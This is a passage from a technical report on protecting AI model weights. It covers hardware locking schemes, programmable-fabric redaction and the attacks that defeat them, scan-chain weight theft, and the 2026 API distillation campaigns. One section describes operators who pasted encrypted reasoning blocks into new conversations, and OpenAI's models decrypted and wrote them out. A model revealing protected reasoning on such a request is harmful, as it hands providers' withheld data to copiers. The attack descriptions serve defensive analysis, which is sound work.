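The right key therefore restores the original model. Li and colleagues tested LLA on four Minitron models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

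| Model | MMLU without a lock | Perplexity without a lock |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 0.546 | 5.44 |
| Minitron 8B | 0.609 | 3.14 |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B | 0.582 | 4.32 |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 0.652 | 1.73 |

LLA plots the scores with wrong keys, averaged over ten random keys, and describes the models as unusable in every configuration. HPNN's sign reversals caused only a slight loss in most configurations. With a 7,168-bit key, which is enough for 2,048 neurons, LLA adds less than 0.1 percent to the number of arithmetic operations. This figure does not include chip area or power.

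### Attacks on LLA's key

Li and colleagues tried two ways of finding the key from a working model's logits. The genetic attack starts with random keys, keeps those that produce outputs closest to the working model's, and combines and alters them to make new keys. The gradient attack replaces the shuffle with a table of adjustable numbers, trains these to match the working model's outputs, and rounds the result to a valid shuffle. The gradient attack did better, and both did better than versions that learned from ordinary text without a working model.

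Attacks restored at most 86 percent of the protected neurons to their original positions when 256 were protected, and at most 38 percent when 8,192 were. When Li and colleagues reversed signs instead of shuffling neurons, the gradient attack recovered the whole key for one of the four models.

These results show that LLA is much harder to attack than HPNN, but each attack ran for at most two hours on one workstation, and a thief who wanted a valuable model could use more machines for much longer. In the 256-neuron case, the best attack left only about 36 neurons out of place, and a longer search could start from there. Li and colleagues argue that the earlier attack on HPNN would fail against LLA because the locked layer is wider than its input and the mixing ties the key bits together, but they did not report testing this.

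The lock also works only if attackers can't run their own model on the chip. Otherwise they could load simple weights, send a single 1 through the switches and see where it comes out, much as Saini and colleagues did with shuffled weights in an enclave. The chip therefore has to check which model it is running, which the lock doesn't do.

If the owner started from a public model, an attacker could also apply the known mixing to the public weights and look for the most similar rows in the locked file. This might reveal the shuffle without any queries, though nobody seems to have tried it on LLA.

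### Soft and hard locks

HPNN and LLA need new chips. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues from Cambridge, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind instead used differences between existing chips to tie a model to particular hardware. They distinguish soft locks, which make a model less accurate or slower on unauthorised hardware, from hard locks, which reduce its accuracy to chance.

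Their soft locks exploit the fact that chips support different number formats and different ways of skipping weights that are zero. The owner trains the model to do well in an authorised format and badly in another by minimising

L_authorised + λ(ε − L_unauthorised)²

Here L is the model's error in each format, ε is the error the owner wants unauthorised users to get, and λ sets how much this second goal counts. The table gives results for ResNet18, a small image classifier, on photographs in ten classes.

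| Authorised format | Unauthorised format | Authorised accuracy | Unauthorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 90% | 25% |
| 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 90% | 28% |
| 8-bit integer | 8-bit floating point | 47% | 41% |

The last lock failed because it ruined the model for authorised users and barely distinguished the two formats. Even a successful soft lock does little to hinder a thief, because software can imitate the authorised format. For a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this imitation roughly doubled the time needed to process a prompt, a slowdown that a thief who has avoided the cost of training would probably accept.

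A hard lock encrypts the weights with a key calculated from a fingerprint of the device. ResNet18 was 95.4 percent accurate with the right fingerprint and 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing, with a wrong one. One such fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values.

Clifford and colleagues made each guess slower to check by transforming the weights so that even a wrong key produces plausible weights, which forces the attacker to run the model to test each key. On their test model, a guess took 1.3 seconds of processor time, so trying all the keys would take about 16 days on one core or half a day on 32. Each guess would take longer on a larger model.

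But the attacker may not have to guess, because GPUs of the same model generally share this fingerprint, and the paper lists the values for eight of them. A stronger fingerprint uses the pattern of 0s and 1s that appears in a chip's memory when the chip is switched on. It can supply more than 256 bits and identify a single chip, but Clifford and colleagues note on a 2025 poster that it needs firmware support that is currently missing.

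Unlike HPNN and LLA, these hard locks restore the real weights in memory when the model loads. Clifford and colleagues therefore exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware from their threat model. They also say their locks "in no way prevent an adversary from performing model extraction".

### Retraining the locked weights

A thief with some data can ignore the key and train the locked weights until they work. Clifford and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with soft locks against pruning (removing a share of the weights). When the lock targeted the removal of half the weights, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. Retraining was less effective against locks that targeted the removal of 5 or 25 percent, and it did not bring those models back to the level of an unlocked one. Adding random noise to the weights takes much less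 computation than retraining and also restored much of the accuracy in some settings, but hardly any in others.

The designers of key-based locks report better resistance. Chakraborty and colleagues found that repairing an HPNN-locked model, starting from a random wrong key, took more computation than training a new model. *Deep-Lock* (2020), which scrambles the weights with a master key, reports that its lock withstood fine-tuning. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for LLA but did not test it.

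That argument assumes the thief keeps the wrong key and trains around it. The thief could instead discard the locked part and train a replacement. In the smallest Minitron model, the module containing LLA's shuffle has about 57 million weights, or 1.4 percent of the total, and the thief already has the rest in working form. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power might replace the whole protected block by distillation from a working model. HyperTheft, described earlier, needed far fewer queries to train a copy when it started from approximate weights, and a thief attacking LLA would start with exact weights for most of the model.

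### Training on a working chip's answers

A customer with a working chip can distil a new network from its outputs without the key or the locked file. Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* that this makes key-based locks a poor way to protect neural networks.

Grailoo and colleagues considered locking only the most important weights to reduce overhead. In their tests on small image classifiers, some layers mattered much more than others. But they found no selection that withstood distillation and was still small enough to keep the overhead low.

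One proposed defense makes the model's answers less useful for training a copy. The chip cuts off the last digits of a classifier's scores before turning them into probabilities. For example, scores of 4.8, 3.3 and 0.9 might become 4, 3 and 0. The ranking stays the same, but the attacker loses information about how far apart the scores are. This needs no key or extra circuitry.

Cutting the scores to fewer bits reduced the accuracy of stolen models by at least 15 percent on simple images of digits and clothing, and by at least 40 percent for one type of network on photographs of house numbers. The strongest setting, which kept 5 of 16 bits, also reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by 1 to 7 percent.

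The attacker in these tests trained on the damaged probabilities as if they were accurate. A more careful attacker could use only the top-ranked class, which is usually still right. Grailoo and colleagues tested a chip that keeps only the highest probability and sets the others to zero. They found that attackers could still steal the model, and that the stolen copies were more accurate than those trained on truncated scores. The remedy therefore seems to work only until attackers adapt, and it would protect a language model even less, because customers can train on the model's text.

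## Hiding part of an AI chip in a secretly configured programmable fabric

Redaction hides part of a circuit from the factory. The designer replaces that part with an embedded FPGA (eFPGA), a block of programmable logic that has no function until someone loads configuration data called the bitstream. The factory builds the chip with this block empty, and the owner loads the bitstream afterwards. Logic locking instead leaves the whole circuit visible to the factory and adds gates that depend on a key.

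### Lookup tables, routing and the bitstream

Programmable logic looks up its output in a stored table instead of calculating it with fixed gates, as an ordinary circuit does. A lookup table with four inputs stores one output bit for each of the 16 possible combinations of input bits. Depending on how these 16 configuration bits are set, the table can compute any of the 2¹⁶, or 65,536, functions that turn four bits into one.

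A table with two inputs needs only four bits and can act as any two-input gate.

| a | b | Bits for AND | Bits for OR | Bits for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each table has a flip-flop beside it, which holds one bit until the next clock tick, so the fabric can store a state as well as calculate. Other configuration bits set the routing, the switches that connect tables to one another and to the fabric's pins. *ARIANNA* (Collini, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes fabrics that load the whole bitstream through a chain of registers, one bit per clock tick.

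The foundry (the factory that makes the chip) receives the tables and switches without their settings. A two-input table could implement AND, OR, XOR or any of 13 other functions, and the foundry cannot tell from the empty table which one is intended. Likewise, an empty fabric of any size could implement any function that fits inside it.

The foundry can still count the fabric's tables and pins and see what they connect to. *CIPHR* (Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia, 2026) argues that the fixed wiring around redacted blocks is a serious weakness, because an attacker with a library of known designs can look for one whose wiring matches the protected chip. The paper compares this to breaking a cipher using known messages, and lists four eFPGA redaction methods as vulnerable to LATTE, an attack of this kind. Its own method replaces individual gates and wires with programmable parts of random sizes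 and can add dummy logic.

*NuRedact* (Das, Azar and Kamali, 2026) takes the opposite view and calls eFPGA redaction "inherently resilient" to attacks on a circuit's structure. The disagreement is partly about where the attacker looks, since LATTE uses the connections outside the fabric. A foundry that has made many AI chips could probably guess that a block between the weight memory and the arithmetic units controls the loading of weights. The exact sequence of signals would be harder to guess, unless the company had reused a published design.

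### Four controllers in a neural network accelerator

Baddour, Hedayatipour and Rezaei (2025), in *REDACTOR*, applied redaction to an open-source accelerator for image networks. The accelerator has many processing elements, which multiply and add numbers, and its controllers decide which numbers go where and when. Baddour and colleagues redacted four of them:

- The weight-memory controller loads weights from on-chip memory into the processing elements.
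- The multiplexer controller sets the switches that pass data between elements.
- The convolution controller runs the steps of applying a filter across an image.
- The output controller sets and resets the elements' output registers.

They looked for modules whose failure would spread errors through the accelerator, so that a chip with the wrong bitstream would be useless. For each module, they built the simplest fabric that could hold it, once with ordinary four-input lookup tables and once with fracturable ones, which can split into smaller tables that share inputs. The table shows the extra area, power and delay compared with the original designs, and how long a SAT-based attack took to recover the bitstream.

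| Controller | Tables | Bitstream | Area | Power | Delay | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory | Ordinary | 614 bits | +33% | +16% | +27% | 99 seconds |
| Weight memory | Fracturable | 458 bits | +30% | +15% | +24.5% | 7 seconds |
| Multiplexer | Ordinary | 440 bits | +192% | +139% | +2% | 51 seconds |
| Multiplexer | Fracturable | 256 bits | +107% | +49% | +1.6% | 0.26 seconds |
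| Convolution | Ordinary | 1,160 bits | +145% | +105% | +23% | Stopped after 6 hours |
| Convolution | Fracturable | 1,059 bits | +154% | +114% | +23.6% | 81 seconds |
| Output | Ordinary | 66 bits | Very large | Very large | High | 0.1 seconds |
| Output | Fracturable | 79 bits | Very large | Very large | High | 0.08 seconds |

Baddour and colleagues advise against replacing the output controller with programmable fabric because the controller is so small. They consider the overhead of replacing the weight-memory controller reasonable and present this as a way to protect the weights.

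The bitstream hides how the chip moves its weights, but not the weights themselves. Its 614 bits could hold only 38 weights at 16 bits each. The network's weights are in the accelerator's memory, and a thief who copies them from there, or from the file the owner loads, can run them on an ordinary GPU. At most, the thief has to work out the order in which the accelerator stores them. Redaction can stop a foundry from making and selling extra accelerators, which helps the chip designer but doesn't keep a model secret.

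### Recovering the bitstream with a SAT solver

An attacker with a working chip can treat the bitstream as one long key and apply the SAT attack. The routing makes this harder because many wrong switch settings would connect tables in a loop, which can leave a SAT solver stuck repeating the same step.

In 2022, Rezaei, who also worked on REDACTOR, had published with two colleagues an attack that gets around this, called Break and Unroll. It first adds conditions that rule out the loops it can break. For the remaining loops, it copies the circuit several times and feeds each copy's output into the next copy instead of back into the same copy.

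Baddour and colleagues ran this attack on simulations of their own fabrics and recovered seven of the eight bitstreams, all except the one for the convolution controller with ordinary tables. Unrolling that controller took 112 copies, compared with 59 for the weight-memory controller with the same kind of table. They conclude that the weight-memory controller resisted the attack, but their results table lists a time of 99 seconds for it. The controller that did resist is therefore not the module with reasonable overhead, as it more than doubled the area.

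Das and colleagues tried to make strong fabrics smaller. They removed the unused blocks from a standard fabric and packed the rest into an irregular shape, which reduced the area by up to a factor of nine. They then ran a similar SAT attack on ten redacted modules from processors, encryption circuits and other designs. The attack recovered the bitstreams of two adders, each a little over 900 bits long, after 2.3 and 11.3 hours. On the other eight modules, it ran out of time or memory.

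According to Collini and colleagues, resistance to SAT attacks depends more on the fabric than on the function inside it. But one of the eight modules that survived the attacks had the same bitstream length as one of the adders and needed the same number of copies. The function seems to matter too, or the attack on that module may only have needed a few more hours. Das and colleagues ran the attacks on a desktop computer, and a determined attacker could use much more computing power.

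### Learning a fabric's function from its pins

An attacker who can find out what the configured fabric does may not need the bitstream. *FuncTeller* (Han, Shayan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that only sends inputs to the fabric and reads its outputs, using no information about the fabric's size or layout.

An attacker has to try all 2ⁿ input combinations of an arbitrary function of n bits, because the last untried one could still give either 0 or 1. Twenty inputs allow about a million combinations. The IBEX processor, one of the test circuits, has 1,386 inputs, so its number of combinations has more than 400 digits.

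Real circuits are far more regular. Design software simplifies them to save space, and the result usually follows short rules such as "output 1 whenever a is 1 and b is 0". Such a rule covers every combination of the other inputs. FuncTeller finds these rules by starting from an input that produces a 1 and changing one bit at a time.

Suppose a hidden function outputs 1 if a is 1 and b is 0, or if c and d are both 1. The attacker starts with the input (1, 0, 1, 0).

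| Inputs tried (a, b, c, d) | Answers | What the attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | A starting point |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | a must be 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | b must be 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | c doesn't matter |
| (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 1 | d doesn't matter |

This gives the rule that a is 1 and b is 0. The attacker then looks for another input that gives 1 but doesn't fit the rule, such as (0, 0, 1, 1). Repeating the procedure from there produces the rule that c and d are both 1. FuncTeller searches close to the rules it has already found, because the rules of real circuits tend to lie near one another. In the IBEX processor, Han and colleagues found that every rule differed by at most two bits from another rule for the same output.

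The method saves little with four inputs. With 40, finding one rule takes at most about 900 queries, while trying every combination would take about a trillion. To limit queries, the program tests only a sample of combinations before deciding that an input doesn't matter. If the sample misses the combinations in which that input has an effect, the rule will be wrong for some of them. The recovered function is therefore usually an approximation.

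Han and colleagues measured accuracy by sending random inputs to the original and the copy and counting how often each output bit matched. Guessing would score about 50 percent. They report an average above 85 percent, although the ten results in their main table average 84.7 percent. The table below shows four of the ten, with the results of an earlier method by Chen and colleagues.

| Circuit | Inputs | Earlier method | FuncTeller | Outputs FuncTeller copied exactly |
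|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS processor | 466 | 82% | 95% | 63% |
| IBEX processor | 1,386 | 56.68% | 91% | 16% |
| GPS circuit | 9,707 | Failed to run | 69% | 25% |
| Error-correcting circuit | 41 | 61% | 51% | 0% |

The IBEX attack took about 73 hours. Han and colleagues also attacked seven of the smaller circuits on a physical FPGA board, where the attack was about as accurate and took roughly twice as long.

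FuncTeller fails on the error-correcting circuit because changing any single input that an output depends on always changes that output, so there are no short rules to find. It also did no better than guessing on AES encryption with an unknown key. Han and colleagues suggest that designers redact functions like these, but warn that the hardware might become exponentially larger. A designer who wants to hide an accelerator's controller also has little choice of function.

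### Whether an approximate controller would work

A copy of the IBEX processor with 91 percent accuracy would get about 125 of its 1,385 outputs wrong on an average random input, so it could hardly run a program.

Han and colleagues tested usability on an easier target, an image-blurring circuit with eighteen 16-bit adders in the fabric. They replaced the adders with copies recovered by FuncTeller and blurred a picture of peppers, and the result looked much like the original circuit's output. With random number generators in place of the adders, to imitate an empty fabric, the picture was unrecognisable. Small arithmetic errors make a few pixels slightly too light or too dark, which a viewer may not notice.

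Errors in a controller are more harmful. A wrong address loads the wrong weight, and a wrong state carries over into the next step. If each of the weight-memory controller's 12 outputs were right 91 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be right in about 32 percent of steps.

An attacker who can set and read the flip-flops, however, could copy a controller this small exactly instead of approximating it. The controller has 20 inputs and outputs in total, of which at most 8 are inputs. The fabric with ordinary tables has four blocks of two tables each, and therefore at most eight flip-flops. That makes at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of inputs and flip-flop values, and the attacker could record the correct response to every one. Having to try 2ⁿ combinations protects large blocks of logic, but Baddour and colleagues chose small ones to limit the overhead.

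An engineer who understood the rest of the accelerator might also be able to write a replacement controller without querying the fabric, since the controller delivers known data to known places. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on REDACTOR.

### Approximating the fabric from outside

Other circuits surround the fabric on the chip, so the attacker may not have access to its pins. *MANTIS* (Sathe, Makris and Carrion Schafer, 2023) therefore uses the inputs and outputs of the whole accelerator. The attacker first works out the fixed part of the circuit, either from the design files or by taking apart a chip bought on the open market.

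The attacker then runs ordinary data through a working chip and records the results. For each run, they simulate the fixed circuit to find the fabric's inputs and use a solver to find the outputs the fabric must have produced to give the recorded result. They train a model on these input-output pairs, starting with a simple linear formula and moving to a small neural network if necessary. Finally, they convert the model into a bitstream for the fabric.

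The replacement has to fit in the fabric, keep the same timing and stay within an error limit that the attacker sets. Sathe and colleagues illustrate this with a chip that compresses photographs, a task that can tolerate some errors. Collini and colleagues put the error rate of the recovered bitstreams at 10 to 20 percent, which would be far too high for a controller.

### Querying the fabric and querying the model

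All these attacks need queries that can't be sent by an API user, who can query only the model as a whole. The SAT attack and FuncTeller need to put chosen values on the fabric's own pins, normally through the chip's scan chain. MANTIS needs both data from the accelerator's inputs and outputs and a reconstruction of its circuit.

An API user's queries may not even change what the fabric does. A weight-memory controller would normally go through the same sequence for every picture of the same size, because the network uses the same weights in the same order. Sending more such pictures would only repeat that sequence.

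An API user does not need the bitstream either, because the owner has already configured the chip that answers the queries. So distillation and the attacks on weights described earlier work as they would on any other chip.

| Attack | What the attacker queries | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Break and Unroll | The fabric's pins | A working bitstream |
| FuncTeller | The fabric's pins | An approximate copy of the hidden circuit |
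| MANTIS | The accelerator's inputs and outputs | An approximate copy of the hidden circuit |
| Final-layer extraction | The whole model, with logits | The last layer's weights, up to a linear change |
| Distillation | The whole model | An imitation of the model |

### Whether closing the scan chain is enough

Collini and colleagues expect designers to protect the scan chain, either by blowing fuses after the factory tests the chip or by using a secure design. They argue that this makes all published attacks on eFPGA redaction infeasible, including FuncTeller and MANTIS.

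Han and colleagues are much less confident. They list protections that scramble the scan chain, combine its bits with XOR gates or require a key, and cite attacks that defeated each type. They know of no successful attack on one newer protection, DisORC, which makes the chip give wrong outputs when someone opens the chain. But on one test circuit, a wrong key changed only 11.3 percent of the output bits, when the ideal is 50 percent. They think FuncTeller could still learn an approximate function from outputs that are mostly right.

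The attacks that Han and colleagues cite defeat scrambling and keys, but a blown fuse physically breaks the connection, so an attacker would have to repair it or probe the wires inside the chip. The researchers mention probing as another way to reach the fabric, but it requires far more skill and equipment than using a test port. Blowing the fuse therefore seems the better choice, although the owner then can't use the scan chain to diagnose faults in chips that customers have already installed.

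A blown fuse might not stop MANTIS. Collini and colleagues write that MANTIS requires scan access to the fabric's pins, but Sathe and colleagues say they designed it for attackers who lack that access and can send data to the accelerator directly. The discrepancy may come from an earlier attack that Sathe and colleagues built on, which did assume scan access.

If the owner waits to load the bitstream until the testing company has finished, the testers can query only an empty fabric. They would have to obtain a configured chip later, after the fuse has blown.

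### Reading layer outputs through the scan chain

An open scan chain threatens the weights more directly than any attack on the hidden controller. *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) considers an attacker at a chip-testing company who has a device running a neural network. The attacker lets the network run for a set number of clock cycles, switches the chip to test mode and reads the register that holds a neuron's output after ReLU.

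In one example, a first-layer neuron has a weight of 0.0385 for the first input and a constant of −0.0236. The attacker sets all the other inputs to zero. The neuron stays off until the first input reaches about 0.61. The register holds 0.0303 when that input is 1.4 and 0.0688 when it is 2.4. Since the input rose by 1, the difference between the two register values, 0.0385, is the weight. Subtracting 1.4 × 0.0385 from 0.0303 then gives the constant, −0.0236.

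This is almost as easy as the attack on the linear model in the first section, because the attacker can see each neuron separately. They don't have to search for corners in the final output or work out which neuron caused each one. They can also get the scale and sign of the weights, which queries alone leave uncertain, directly from the register.

In the second layer, changing one input to the network affects many neurons at once. The attacker already knows the first layer's weights, so a solver can find an input that turns on only one first-layer neuron. Any change in a second-layer neuron then depends on a single unknown weight. If that weight and the second-layer neuron's constant are both negative, the neuron outputs zero and reveals nothing, so the attacker also turns on another first-layer neuron with a positive weight to keep it active. The same steps work for later layers.

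Potluri and Aysu tested the attack on a network with 100,480 weights, the same size as the largest network in the 2020 query-only experiments. They needed about 43,000 queries instead of 3 million, and the largest error in any weight was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. They attacked a software simulation of an accelerator with 64-bit numbers, not a physical chip. Real accelerators often use less precise numbers, which would limit how finely the attacker could measure each weight.

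Redacting the weight-memory controller would not prevent this attack, because on a working chip the controller still delivers the right weights and the register fills with the right results. Potluri and Aysu suggest adapting protections from encryption chips, including a design called Secure Scan. However, Han and colleagues list Secure Scan among the designs that attackers have already defeated, so copying it unchanged may not protect an accelerator.

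### Reading the configuration directly

An attacker who can read the bitstream doesn't have to query the fabric. Das, Dasgupta, Han and their colleagues all exclude such an attacker from their threat models and rely on other protections for the bitstream. A common one is to store it encrypted and decrypt it only inside the chip.

In 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar broke the bitstream encryption of Xilinx's 7-Series, a widely used family of stand-alone FPGAs. They altered an encrypted bitstream so that the chip decrypted a small part of it and wrote the result to a register they could read after a reset. They repeated this to obtain the whole configuration without learning the key. The flaw is in the silicon, so Xilinx could not remove it from existing chips with an update.

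An embedded fabric has its own loading circuit and may not share this flaw. Han and colleagues say that newer protections stop the known extraction attacks, but Dasgupta and colleagues warn that side channels and probes inside the chip can still expose a bitstream. An attacker who obtained the bitstream would have an exact copy of the hidden controller, without FuncTeller's errors, but would still not have the weights.

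## Copying a model's abilities through its API: the distillation campaigns of 2026

Anyone with query access to a model can copy its abilities without stealing its weights, by saving its answers and training a different model on them. No enclave, secret key or hidden circuit prevents this. In 2026, US AI developers and government agencies accused several Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale. The accusers call it adversarial distillation, because the original model's developer has not authorised it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that developers also distil their own models, usually to make smaller and more efficient versions.

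### From answers to a trained copy

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". CNAS (2026), a US think tank, explains that a copier can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. For example, a copier who wants the student to get better at programming asks the teacher mostly for programs.

The student normally starts as a language model that already writes fluently. It reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely. The program tries to minimise

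L = −(1/n) × [ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives each one after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the student gives the tokens of a two-token answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, L is about 1.50. If training raises them to 0.8 and 0.6, L falls to about 0.37. After training on many such answers, the student also responds more like the teacher to prompts that the copier never sent.

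The copier can also let the student write the answers and use the teacher only to score them. The copier then trains the student on those scores with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

None of these methods gives the copier the original weights, and the student often has a different architecture and size. The collected answers would not even contain enough information to work out the teacher's weights. The largest campaigns described below involved 16 million exchanges. If each answer had 1,000 tokens with 2 bits of new information per token, the whole collection would hold 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 6 percent of the information in the 70-billion-weight model used earlier to calculate the minimum for exact extraction. This is enough for a copier because the student already has most of what it needs, such as grammar and common facts, and has to learn only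 what the teacher does better.

### Why reasoning traces are useful

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and they often hide it from users.

Suppose a copier asks how long a 240-litre tank will take to empty if it is three-quarters full and loses 6 litres a minute. The answer is 30 minutes. A student trained only on this answer could learn a false rule, such as dividing the tank's size by 8 or multiplying the rate of loss by 5, since both also give 30. The trace includes the teacher's steps: 240 × 0.75 = 180, then 180 ÷ 6 = 30. A student trained on these steps is more likely to solve a similar problem with different numbers.

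OpenAI tested the value of reasoning traces in a study of how hacking skills transfer, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It gave one copy the teacher's exact reasoning and the other the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a user normally sees.

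After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training, that student stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better when both had less. OpenAI still concludes from this internal study that hiding the traces may limit the transfer of dangerous skills. But the result also suggests that visible answers and summaries already teach a student a good deal.

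### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions to avoid censorship |
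| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says resellers spread requests over large networks of accounts, on both its own API and cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

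Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other firms. It says some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

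Limiting the number of requests per account would not have stopped the campaigns, because each account sent fewer than 700 on average, which an ordinary programmer could send in a few weeks. In September, Anthropic reported an operation that was spread even more thinly. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers were relayed to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day.

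Other US developers made similar complaints in February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a Google report of a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to copy how Gemini reasons in languages other than English. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers and had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to more elaborate training methods. In April, a White House memo alleged that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International.

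### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

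The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the real cost of data obtained from other companies' models.

Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. The error is a reason not to treat the lists of models as exact, but it doesn't show that the wider accusation is false.

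### Reasoning drawn out through the model's replies

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the internal record that OpenAI withholds from users. This case is the closest to the perfect-enclave argument, because the models' answers revealed the protected reasoning even though the encryption was not broken.

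According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's service encrypts this record of the model's reasoning and sends it to the customer's program as a block that the program can't read. The program returns the block with its next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without OpenAI having to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. They didn't need the encryption key, a stolen database or access to anyone's stored conversations.

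The activity began on 1 July with few requests. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four per user. It later connected more than 15,000 users to the same kind of activity and stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI did not publish how many of these attempts succeeded.

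OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators were working together. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more for security reasons (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

Independent researchers confirmed that this kind of attack worked. In early July, they gave encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. They published the results in August in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The same attacks no longer worked after the researchers reported the problem to the companies.

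### Replies from China and the objection about training data

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It argued that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened countermeasures if the US used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI companies.

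In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In October, Anthropic accused Z.AI of trying to distil Claude for its GLM-5.3 model, and Z.AI did not immediately answer Reuters.

Critics also object that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. The copyright newsletter article *distilling the arguments down* quotes an early 2025 headline, "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York.

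The parallel is fairly close. Anthropic has defended its use of copyrighted text as fair use, partly on the grounds that this use does not prevent sales of the original works. Authors reply that AI products compete with them, and Anthropic now makes much the same complaint about distilled models. The fake accounts are a separate matter, because creating them involves deceiving the provider, whatever one thinks about training data. Even if the objection is right, it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

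US companies distil other companies' models too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models, calls distillation from closed APIs a long-standing grey area. It notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models that anyone can download, and cites Elon Musk's court testimony about his company xAI distilling OpenAI's models.

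### How much the copies gained

No outsider seems to have measured how much any of the accused companies gained. The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the harvested answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do this with the real data. OpenAI's study shows that a student model can learn cybersecurity skills from a teacher model, but OpenAI chose both the student and the data.

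Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it doesn't measure how much. It also has a stake in this claim, because it supports export controls on advanced chips, and some people have argued from this progress that the controls don't work. Just Security accepts that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", but it relies on the same companies' disclosures.

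The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable model for hacking among those with downloadable weights. The centre assessed what GLM-5.3 can do, not how much of that ability came from Claude. Z.AI's engineers could have produced some or most of it without Claude.

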